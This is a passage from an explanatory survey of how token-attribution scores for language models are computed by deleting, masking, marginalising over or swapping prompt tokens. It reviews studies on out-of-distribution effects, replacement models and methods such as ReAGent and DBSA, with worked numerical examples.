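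This reply seems right, and it means the problem is in how the scores are interpreted, not in how they are measured. The scores show what happens when a word is removed, but it would be a mistake to read them as showing what the model had learned about that word.

The argument is weaker for large language models than for the dictionary classifier because the second premise is less secure. The web contains headlines, hasty notes and sentences with missing words, so a model trained on it has had some chance to learn to handle them. How far the third premise holds then depends on how strange the altered prompt is. A prompt missing one adjective may be entirely familiar to the model, but one with half its tokens replaced by masks probably isn't.

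### Five ways to remove a token

Hase and colleagues also tested whether some removal methods disturb a model less than others. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older models trained to fill in masked words. For each model and each of two classification tasks, they trained ten copies with different random seeds. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured the drop in accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference between methods to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were to the model.

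One study compared deleting tokens, replacing them with a mask token, blocking the model's attention to them, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging over likely replacements (marginalisation). Blocked attention and mask tokens did best. For RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocked attention did. One difference, noted in the paper's supplement, is that blocking attention leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions. For BERT on SST-2, zeroed embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens.

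Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best technique. This result is hard to interpret, because accuracy is only a rough guide to how familiar an input is. If a second model fills half of a film review with likely words, the new review may be fluent but express a different opinion. A classifier that labels it correctly is then marked wrong, because the test still uses the original label.

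They addressed this by training the models on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. Each training batch included a second copy of every example, with the same label but most of its tokens removed. They call this Counterfactual Training. The retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered inputs, and nearly all the differences between the removal techniques disappeared. On ordinary inputs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six tasks. The largest drop was 1.5 points, on a task about evidence in medical trials, and accuracy did not fall on FEVER, a fact-checking task.

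That adds little work for someone who is training a classifier anyway, but someone who uses a commercial language model through an API can't do it. Retraining also produces a new model, and by Hase and colleagues' reasoning, explanations of the new model don't apply to the old one. They avoid this problem by recommending that people train and explain the same model, which requires planning for explanations before training.

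### Measuring how strange the altered prompts are

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) studied models that predict the next token, as current large language models do. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters. One had been trained to follow instructions in general, and they fine-tuned the other on the experiment's classification tasks.

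They used the model's own probabilities to decide whether an input was OOD. They computed the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text, of 200 original sentences and took the 99th percentile as the threshold. An altered sentence above the threshold counted as OOD. About 1 per cent of ordinary sentences would also exceed it, so an OOD rate of around 1 per cent means that the altered text was no stranger than normal.

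Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used an attribution method to identify the most important tokens in each of 200 sentences from SST-2. They replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens in five steps and averaged the results. The ranges below cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three versions of an editor model.

| Treatment of the important tokens | OOD share, instruction-tuned model | OOD share, fine-tuned model |
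|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Left in the text, with attention blocked | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewritten by an editor model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The mask token was among the best choices for BERT but is one of the worst here. BERT's training included masks throughout, while a model trained to predict the next token has had no comparable exposure to them. The effect of deletion also depends on how the tokens are selected. Deletion pushed 20 per cent of the sentences over the threshold when a gradient method selected the tokens, but 81 per cent when KernelSHAP selected them.

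The low figures for the fine-tuned model need careful interpretation, because the damaged sentences were just as ungrammatical for it as for the instruction-tuned one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes of style, because training on one task erodes its general knowledge of language. The fine-tuned model may cope better with damaged text, or its probabilities may have become a less reliable sign of damage. Its figures are somewhat higher on AG-News, a set of news items sorted into four topics, where deletion pushed up to 8.8 per cent of the inputs over the model's threshold.

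The editor is a second language model that rewrites the important tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three editors, one from GPT-J-6B and two from smaller Pythia models. In each training example, they blanked out between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens, added the correct label, and had the editor reproduce the full text. For instance, an editor learns to restore "a clear sense of purpose" from "a clear ___ of ___" and the label "positive".

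They then used the editors to compare attribution methods. Each method picks the top 10 per cent of the tokens, and the editor replaces them with words that suit the model's second choice of label. If the model's prediction doesn't flip, the editor tries again with 20 per cent, and so on up to 50. The method that needs the fewest changed tokens to flip the prediction counts as the most faithful.

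An editor keeps the text natural by giving it new content. If it turns "a clear sense of purpose" into "a clear lack of purpose", the phrase is still fluent but has the opposite sentiment. Comparing the model's outputs for the two phrases shows how much the choice between "sense" and "lack" affects them, but not what the model would do if the phrase had no sentiment.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh next tested whether the choice of replacement affects which attribution method ranks highest. For each sentence, they ranked the methods by how many tokens had to change before the prediction flipped. They repeated the ranking with each of the three editors and four kinds of removal, then correlated the rankings. For the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar results. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the rankings from the four kinds of removal correlated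 poorly. A researcher could therefore recommend a different attribution method depending on whether she deleted or masked tokens.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think that out-of-distribution inputs are the likely cause, but two other things may contribute. The three editors learned the same task from the same data, which may explain some of their agreement. The attribution methods also differed less for the instruction-tuned model, which makes any ranking less stable. With one editor on SST-2, the best method for that model needed changes to 40.8 per cent of the tokens, compared with 44.8 per cent for a random choice. For the fine-tuned model, the figures were 33.4 and 44.6 per cent.

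Deleting one token is a much milder edit than any of these. In a 20-token sentence, the experiment replaced between two and ten tokens, while leave-one-out removes one, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't carry over to leave-one-out scores. It applies more directly to Shapley values and to surrogates like ContextCite's, which also use prompts with many units missing. However, ContextCite usually removes whole sentences, which damages the grammar less.

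Deleting a single word, such as "not", can greatly change a prompt's meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) compared gradual deletion with one-word changes and concluded that language models fail mainly on short edits that alter the meaning, such as a different quantifier or unit. The number of deleted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the prompt's meaning has changed.

### How well models cope with pruned prompts

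For at least some tasks, people can shorten prompts by deleting words without badly disrupting a language model's output. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) used an attribution method on a small BERT model to rank the tokens of a prompt, deleted the lowest-ranked ones and sent the rest to a larger model. They wanted to save money on API calls, but their results are also evidence of how much damage deletion does.

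They tested five models, from Llama-3 8B to OpenAI's o3-mini, on film reviews, news summaries, common-sense questions and school mathematics. These are the results for o3-mini with GlobEnc, one of the two attribution methods they tried:

| Task and measure | Full prompt | 80% of tokens | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 95.7% | 95.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Common-sense questions, accuracy | 84.5% | 82.6% | 80.2% | 78.5% |
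| News summaries, word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | 22.1 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| School mathematics, solved at first attempt | 96.1% | 72.4% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

The model classified film reviews almost as accurately from half the tokens as from the full text, although the remaining text was far from grammatical. This was partly because of which tokens were kept. When DecompX, the other attribution method, was used to select them, accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

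Choosing tokens at random worked better than DecompX on this task. o3-mini classified about 95 per cent of the reviews correctly when given a random 80 per cent of the tokens, and 89 per cent when given a random half. A review usually expresses its opinion several times, so random deletion rarely removes every sign of it. These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the OOD worry, which is that ungrammatical and improbable text always makes a model's answer useless.

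The mathematics results are weak evidence for or against an effect of oddness. A problem about someone who has 12 apples and gives away 5 can't be solved once the "5" is deleted, however well the model handles broken grammar. When Raiyan and colleagues kept a random 80 per cent of the tokens, o3-mini solved only about 37 per cent of the problems. Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from lost information, which a removal score is supposed to measure.

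Models did well on three of the tasks even with randomly chosen tokens, so Raiyan and colleagues suggested that the test questions and answers had been in the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined this explanation on other tests, mostly with newer models such as Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. They searched the OLMo models' public training data for test items and found that items whose text appeared there were no more robust to damage than the rest.

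The choice of test mattered more than the size of the model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept without nouns. For example, a model that falls from 90 to 70 per cent on a choice between three answers keeps about 65 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The language models other than Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 36 to 70 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a similar test whose writers set out to fool strong models. Size made little difference. On MNLI, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 kept 68 per cent and the 32-billion version 70 per cent. Grok 4.7 kept 43 per cent on MNLI and 38 per cent on ANLI, though it ran on only 400 items per test.

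Word-level scores could still be distorted. Deleting a word can make an answer less probable without changing it. A score based on log-probabilities includes that drop, but accuracy and comparisons of two responses miss it. If broken grammar causes part of the drop, the accuracy figures for pruned prompts will not reflect it.

When a token is deleted, a model may also reach the same answer by using other words. Contradictory sentences written for MNLI often contain words like "not" and "never", so a model can sometimes guess the label from these words alone. To test this on material that no model had seen, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new sentence pairs, some in MNLI's style and others without the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which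 removed words like "not", the seven models tested did better on the pairs without those cues. A noun could therefore get a low score in a deletion test even if the model relied on it when reading the full sentence, because the model can fall back on "not" once the noun is missing.

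## Replacing a token with likely alternatives

Much of the damage from deleting a token comes from the gap it leaves in the sentence. An experimenter can fill the gap with another word, but the score then depends on which word she picks. Marginalisation instead tries many replacements and averages the results, giving more weight to words that are more likely in that sentence.

Two groups proposed this method for text classifiers in 2020. Harbecke and Alt published it first, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. Kim, Yi and colleagues gave it its usual name, input marginalisation, in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*.

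### How the average works

The method needs a second model to propose replacements. Kim and colleagues used BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Write x₋ᵢ for the input with token i hidden, c for a candidate replacement, and q(c | x₋ᵢ) for BERT's probability for that candidate. The experimenter puts each candidate into the gap, runs the model she wants to explain, and notes the probability p(y | x₋ᵢ, c) of its original answer y. The weighted average is

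p̄ᵢ = Σ_c q(c | x₋ᵢ) × p(y | x₋ᵢ, c)

and the score is the difference in log-odds between the original input and this average:

sᵢ = log [ p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x)) ] − log [ p̄ᵢ / (1 − p̄ᵢ) ]

Log-odds magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 counts for about ten times as much as a fall from 0.55 to 0.51. If y is a long response from a language model, its probability is tiny and its log-odds almost equal its log-probability.

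Here is an invented example. A classifier reads "The film was good" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.95. BERT proposes three words for the last position:

| Replacement | BERT's probability | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.291 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.776. In natural logarithms, the log-odds are 2.94 for the original sentence and 1.24 for the average, so "good" scores 1.70. If deleting the word leaves "The film was" with a probability of 0.60, the log-odds fall to 0.41 and "good" scores 2.54. Deletion may have inflated the score by leaving the sentence unfinished, but the replacement score may be too low, because "good" is one of its own replacements and supplies more than half of the average.

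The full sum runs over BERT's 30,522 tokens, and each one needs a run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues dropped every candidate with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 on average, and the scores still correlated at 0.9999 with the full ones. A cut-off of 0.001 left 33 candidates and gave a correlation of 0.993. Even with this cut-off, a 20-token sentence takes about 660 runs, while leave-one-out takes 21.

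One of their examples shows an error that the extra work can correct. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, which would credit the comma with some of the positive sentiment. When they used likely replacements instead, the comma got almost no credit. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation and 0.175 with padding.

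Comparing a token with likely alternatives can also change the sign of its score. In a negative review that called something a "bit" disappointing, marginalisation gave "bit" a negative score for the label "negative". Many likely replacements, such as "very", would make the criticism harsher, so "bit" softens it by comparison. Overwriting the word with padding didn't reveal this effect.

Harbecke and Alt subtract probabilities instead of log-odds. They also compute the standard deviation of the classifier's output over the replacements, which captures variation that an average does not show. For example, they sampled 100 replacements for "forced" in the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The classifier stayed certain that the review was negative when the word was "cold", but the probability of a negative review fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful". The standard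 deviation in this example is 0.36. It describes the position rather than the word, because it is the same whichever word the sentence originally contained.

Replacement scores differed considerably from deletion scores. The correlation between them was 0.60 on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, and 0.52 on film reviews, but only 0.25 on a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is the property the classifier detects.

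### ReAGent

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted replacement to models that generate text. Their method explains one generated token at a time and replaces many prompt tokens at once:

1. Give every prompt token a random starting score.
2. Pick 30 per cent of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts for those positions.
3. Measure how far the probability of the generated token has fallen, and call the drop Δ.
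4. Add ln[(1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)] to the score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from every token left in place.
5. Replace the lowest-scoring tokens, 70 per cent of them by default, with RoBERTa's predictions. If the generated token is still among the model's three most probable next tokens, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A final rescaling, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

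If one round lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10, Δ is 0.5. Each replaced token then gains ln 3, or 1.10, and every other token loses 1.10. If a replaced token and an unreplaced one had equal scores before the round, the replaced one now has nine times the other's share. An irrelevant token gains as much as an important one replaced in the same round, and only further rounds with different random selections can separate them. Zhao and Shan therefore average three separate runs. Inseq, an open-source attribution library, includes a version that keeps the five highest-scoring tokens in step 5 and stops after at most 3,000 rounds.

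In one test prompt, a traveller arrives in Tennessee, phones her husband, and says she is staying in her favourite city. GPT-2 continues with "Nashville". ReAGent assigned the most importance to "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients also assigned importance to the irrelevant sentence about the phone call. Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven gradient, attention and surrogate methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons.

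To test whether the replacements need to be plausible, they also drew replacements at random from the vocabulary or from words of the same part of speech. The table uses two of their faithfulness measures. Soft-NC rises if partly erasing high-scoring tokens changes the output a lot, and Soft-NS rises if mostly keeping those tokens preserves the output.

| Source of replacements | Average rounds, range over six models | Models with the best Soft-NC | Models with the best Soft-NS |
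|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's predictions | 108–364 | 0 | 1 |
| Random tokens | 3,126–4,878 | 6 | 2 |
| Same part of speech | 1,554–2,810 | 0 | 3 |

RoBERTa's replacements made the method far faster but not more faithful by these measures. Random tokens gave the best Soft-NC for every model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random version ran at least eight times as many rounds, which gave it more chances to separate the tokens. For the largest OPT model it averaged 4,878 rounds against a limit of 5,000, so most of those runs probably never met the stopping rule. Still, the results don't support the idea that ReAGent scores well because its replacements are natural.

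### Words that the context gives away

Because the original word is among its own replacements, a word that BERT can guess easily will get a low score. Let q be BERT's probability for the original word, p the model's output with that word in place, and m its average output over all the other candidates. Then

p − p̄ = (1 − q)(p − m)

The first factor depends only on BERT and approaches zero as the word becomes predictable. The second measures how much the model's output depends on having this word instead of another.

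Suppose an earlier sentence makes "good" almost certain, so that BERT's probabilities are 0.98 for "good", 0.015 for "great" and 0.005 for "bad". If the classifier responds to each word as before, the average is 0.946 and the score of "good" drops from 1.70 to 0.09.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, illustrate the problem with a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". A classifier has to decide whether a second sentence, in which the people prepare cars for racing, contradicts it. With one word hidden at a time, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963, so all three words score near zero, although the contradiction lies in the difference between balloons and cars. The scores stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer new random weights, in each of three trials, which suggests that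 the scores contain little information about the classifier.

Such words are common. On three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word in 49 to 65 per cent of cases, and BERT gave those correct guesses an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues infer that a word predicted with probability 0.81 can score at most 0.19. By the formula above, this limit holds for differences in probability but not in log-odds. If the classifier gives 0.999 with that word and 0.5 with any other, the weighted average is 0.904 and the log-odds fall by 4.66, which is a large score. So the effect is strongest for almost certain words like "hot", and a confident classifier can offset it for other predictable words.

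One remedy is to leave the original word out of the average. In the example where BERT gives "good" a probability of 98 per cent, the other two candidates then have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the score rises from 0.09 to 1.90. Pham and colleagues object that if a word is fully predictable, all the alternatives are implausible, and inserting them produces the kind of odd text that marginalisation was meant to avoid. "Prepare open air balloons" is an example from BERT's list.

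### Marginalisation against leave-one-out

Pham and colleagues also disputed the evidence that marginalisation is more accurate. Kim and colleagues had replaced the highest-scoring words in a review with BERT's suggestions, one after another, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A method that finds the important words should produce a fast fall and therefore a small area under the curve. Marginalisation did better than overwriting words with a padding or "unknown" token, but Kim and colleagues hadn't included plain deletion. Pham and colleagues added it and ran the test in two ways:

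| Test on film reviews (lower is better) | Scores from marginalisation | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replace important words with BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Delete important words | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores better than the other when the test changes the text the same way that method does, so neither result shows which method is more faithful.

They then removed the highest-scoring words from every training and test example, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed words were more useful. With a tenth of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6 per cent for leave-one-out and 76.2 per cent for marginalisation, a small but statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The other five comparisons showed no significant difference. Removing a random tenth left accuracy at 89.2 per cent, so both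 methods find useful words.

Leave-one-out also agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, especially in long passages, although that is evidence only of plausibility.

The likely reason is that deleting one word did little damage for a replacement to repair. Deleting a word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, and replacing it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.9 points. LIME, which deletes about half the words at a time, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. BERT's replacements did help there. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's first suggestions, the new scores were better at identifying useful words. Deleting the highest-scoring 30 per cent of words and retraining left an accuracy of 70.8 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for ordinary LIME.

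These results come from BERT classifiers, and a large model writing a long response may behave differently. They suggest that the extra calls are more useful when a method removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues also think that marginalisation may be more useful for phrases than for single words, since removing a phrase does more harm.

### Added information and reliance

A defender of marginalisation can reply that a near-zero score for "hot" is correct, because the word adds nothing once a reader has seen "air balloons". Harbecke and Alt describe their scores this way, as the value of the information that a unit adds for the model.

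Other methods measure a similar quantity on purpose. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, start with the words just before a generated token and extend the context leftwards, one token at a time. Each token's score is how much closer adding it brings the model's prediction to the one made from the full context. In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, "owl" and "swooped" caused large changes in the prediction of "birds" after "mortally afraid of". A high score may mean that the token supplies something the words after it do not. Cífka and Liutkus warn that it doesn't mean the token is important in isolation.

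The reply is right about what the score measures, but accepting it means that a low score for a guessable word doesn't show whether the model relied on that word. Deletion has the same limitation. Researchers who work with tabular data have had the same dispute. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of filling in a missing feature. The "observational" way draws values that fit the known features, as BERT draws words that fit the sentence. The "interventional" way draws values without regard to the known features, so it can produce impossible combinations.

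One experiment used a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. Interventional Shapley values gave it no importance, but observational ones gave it some because it correlates with waist size and other features the model uses.

Which answer is more useful depends on the question. In a second experiment, simulated loan applicants changed the features that an explanation ranked highest, and their predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. In a third, the observational ranking found more of the genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are true to the model and observational scores are true to the data. Someone debugging a language model usually wants scores that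 are true to the model, but input marginalisation provides something closer to observational scores.

The parallel isn't exact, because marginalising one word at a time can't give credit to a word that the model ignores. No replacement for that word would change the output. Errors of this kind only make scores too low. The body mass index problem returns when BERT's replacements are used in Shapley values, where many words are missing at once. An ignored word can then get credit because it helps BERT predict the words that the model does use.

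*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers the extreme case, in which two features are equal in every example. Observational scores are then the same whichever of the two a model uses. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), only interventional scores can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index. That paper calls interventional scores "marginal", which is not the sense used in the name of Kim and colleagues' method. The equivalent for text is to draw replacements without regard to context, which again produces sentences like "prepare seven air balloons".

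### The second model's influence

Marginalisation scores depend on the model that proposes the replacements as well as on the model under study. Suppose a prompt contains "The nurse said she was tired", and the output would change sharply if "she" were "he". A masked model that has learned a strong stereotype might give "she" a probability of 0.95, while another gives it 0.60. If the other candidates have the same average effect, the drop in probability under the formula for predictable words is eight times as large with the second masked model. A masked model with the same bias that the experimenter is looking for may therefore hide it.

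Kim and colleagues varied the source of the probabilities. Giving every token the same weight produced explanations that they judged inaccurate, and weighting tokens by their overall frequency was only slightly better. Ordinary BERT did well but assigned some positive sentiment to the words "movie" (0.631) and "film" (0.256). After they trained BERT further on film reviews, those scores fell to 0.321 and 0.007, which they took as a sign of more accurate explanations. They may be right, since neither word expresses praise. But a BERT trained on reviews will also predict both words more easily, and this alone would lower their scores, regardless of how the classifier used them.

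Harbecke and Alt add that a language model can produce words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task, and that even good models sometimes produce ungrammatical ones.

### Using the model's own probabilities

The experimenter wouldn't need a second model if the model under study were used to generate the replacements. But most large language models predict each token only from the text to its left, so the replacements may not fit the text that follows. For example, "a" is a likely next word after "The patient is", but it doesn't fit the gap in "The patient is ___ allergic to penicillin".

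The method that Shilpika and colleagues published in May 2026 solves this with Bayes' rule. It weights each candidate by its probability after the text on the left, multiplied by the probability of the text on the right once the candidate is in place:

q(c) = P(c | left) × P(right | left, c) / Σ_c′ P(c′ | left) × P(right | left, c′)

Take three candidates with invented probabilities:

| Candidate | After "The patient is" | "allergic to penicillin" after the candidate | Resulting weight |
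|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | 0.00000001 | 0.1% |
| not | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 33% |
| severely | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 67% |

The most likely word from the left becomes negligible once the rest of the sentence counts. The score of a token is then the log-probability of the original response r minus the logarithm of its average probability over the replacements:

A = log P(r | prompt) − log Σ_c q(c) × P(r | prompt with c)

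A single pass through the prompt and response with candidate c in place gives both the probability of the text to the right of c and the probability of the response. However, the method needs a pass for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt, which takes many hours on a powerful processor. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most probable candidates but haven't tested this. A shortlist based on the left context alone could miss words like "severely". The method also needs log-probabilities for the prompt itself, which rules out most commercial models.

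In one case the replacements led to a better prompt. The original prompt contained a text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to a question about the launch date. The tokenizer had split the label into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score, meaning the muddled response was less probable with "age" than with the average replacement. The leading alternative was "entence", the end of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model clearly answered 1997.

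Using the model's own probabilities removes the second model's bias but not the problem of predictable words, because the original token is still among the candidates. Shilpika and colleagues do report a number that helps to spot such words. The entropy of a position,

H = −Σ_c q(c) log q(c)

is zero if the context fixes the token completely, and highest if every token is equally likely. Most tokens with scores near zero had low entropy, so the context had largely given them away and the model may or may not have relied on them. If a token has a score near zero and high entropy, the explanation is different: the context left the word open, and on average the choice made little difference to the response.

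The older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more tokens with scores near zero and high entropy. Shilpika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had not fully learned the distribution of their training data. That is possible, but a reasonable prompt can also contain details that are hard to guess and irrelevant to the answer, such as a character's name.

They compared their scores with those of five other methods, including LIME and ReAGent, on seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Their scores were better or close in most cases. At least one of the tests removed the top-ranked tokens step by step and put other tokens in their place, so it may favour methods based on replacement, a bias Pham and colleagues found with BERT.

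## Swapping a token for a synonym or near neighbour

A synonym swap uses only words with roughly the same meaning and grammatical role, such as "physician" for "doctor" in the story prompt, whereas marginalisation allows any word that is likely in the gap, even "bad" in place of "good". The swap changes the spelling, how common the word is and how formal it sounds, and it may change the number of tokens. It also changes the word's associations, since "doctor" is a title for people with PhDs and "physician" isn't.

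If the story changes a great deal, and the two words mean the same thing in this context, the output depended on the wording. If it barely changes, the choice between the two words made little difference, but "doctor" could still be important because its meaning stayed in the prompt.

A score based on the log-probability of the original response is also affected by the model's tendency to reuse the prompt's words. If the original story contains "doctor" twenty times, a model given the "physician" prompt will probably write "physician" more often, so the original text becomes much less probable even if the plot would be the same. Comparing newly written stories by meaning avoids this problem.

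### Finding a substitute

The obvious source of replacement words is a dictionary such as WordNet, which groups English synonyms by sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" keeps the meaning, but "urge" belongs to a different sense of "recommend" and doesn't fit.

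Chiang and Lee studied programs that attack text classifiers by swapping words for supposed synonyms. One program pooled WordNet's synonyms for every sense of a word. Only 20.2 per cent of its 26,600 swaps matched the word's sense in the original sentence, and 75.4 per cent used a synonym for another sense. The program searched for swaps that misled a classifier, so bad synonyms may be overrepresented among them. A careful experimenter would do better, but would first have to identify the sense of each word being replaced.

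She could instead look for tokens whose embeddings lie close to the original's. These near neighbours need not be synonyms, because training tends to place words that occur in similar contexts close together. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) uses "hot" and "cold", which both describe temperature, to explain why antonyms often share a cluster. Likewise, "seven" and "eight" fit the same sentences, as do "Seattle" and "Portland", so a near-neighbour swap can change a dose or a city when the experimenter meant to change only the wording.

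Some neighbours are similar in spelling but not in meaning. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), "farness" was the fifth-nearest neighbour of "fairness" in a GPT-4 embedding. A vocabulary may also contain separate tokens for "What", "what" and " what" with a leading space, according to *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025). Swapping one of these for another tests the effect of a capital letter or a space. A token also has a single vector for all its senses, so its neighbours often fit the wrong sense, according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

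One remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts an embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee took 30 candidates per word from a counter-fitted embedding and from BERT, then sorted them with WordNet's help. These are the average numbers in each group of 30:

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
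|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting removed the antonyms but left very few synonyms. The last column may include some usable words that WordNet doesn't list, though Chiang and Lee describe most of the words in that column as unrelated to the original word.

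An experimenter might try to discard bad replacements by checking that the sentence's vector stays similar, but this check can let antonyms through. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), replacing a word with its antonym moved the sentence's vector less than expected in every model tested, perhaps because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

A language model can choose a substitute that fits the whole sentence. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) found in *Think or Step-by-Step?* that GPT-4 suggested more suitable alternatives than traditional tools such as NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. But some words have few or no synonyms. "Seven" has the numeral "7" and little else, a person's name usually has at most a nickname, and words like "the" and "of" have no real equivalents.

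### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, built an attribution method on near-neighbour swaps. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA) needs only a model's responses and a separate embedding model, so it works through an API. It starts from a definition that resembles a derivative:

Sensitivity(tᵢ) = lim ω(S(x), S(x with tᵢ + δ)) / ‖δ‖, as ‖δ‖ → 0

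Here S(x) is the distribution of responses to prompt x, δ is a small change to token tᵢ, and ω measures how much two distributions differ. An API user can't change a token by an arbitrarily small amount, so DBSA replaces it with its nearest neighbours instead. The procedure has six steps:

1. Send the original prompt many times (40 by default in the published code) and keep the responses.
2. Replace one word with a neighbour and send the altered prompt many times too.
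3. Turn each response into a vector with the embedding model, so that answers giving the same advice in different words lie close together.
4. Compute the average distance between responses to the original prompt, between responses to the altered prompt, and between responses to different prompts.
5. Combine the three averages into one number, the energy distance, and test whether chance could explain it.
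6. Average the results over all the neighbours and all the places where the word occurs.

Write D₀₁ for the average distance between responses to different prompts, and D₀₀ and D₁₁ for the averages within the original and the altered prompt. The energy distance is

E = 2D₀₁ − D₀₀ − D₁₁

If responses to the same prompt lie 0.10 apart on average and responses to different prompts lie 0.15 apart, E is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the swap has no effect, the three averages should be nearly equal and E should be close to zero.

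To find a p-value, DBSA pools the 80 responses, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and computes E again, repeating this 500 times by default. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an E at least as large as the original E.

For their experiments, Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which they found better than neighbours from word2vec, an older word embedding. One of their prompts begins "A senior executive is accused of insider trading", and the published substitutes show that a supposedly small change can be large. "Trading" could become "market manipulation", which is a different offence. "Accused" could become "alleged", which doesn't fit before "of". The only substitutes for "his" are "their", "its" and "her", and a full stop could become a comma or an exclamation mark, or be deleted.

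### Sign and scale

The paper's printed energy formula uses similarities in place of distances, which reverses its sign. If similarity is one minus distance, the example above becomes 2 × 0.85 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.10. Stronger effects would then get lower scores. A real effect would also have a p-value close to one, because the test counts random divisions with an E at least as large as the observed one. The code in the appendix uses cosine distances, which give the correct sign, so the error may be only in the printed formulas.

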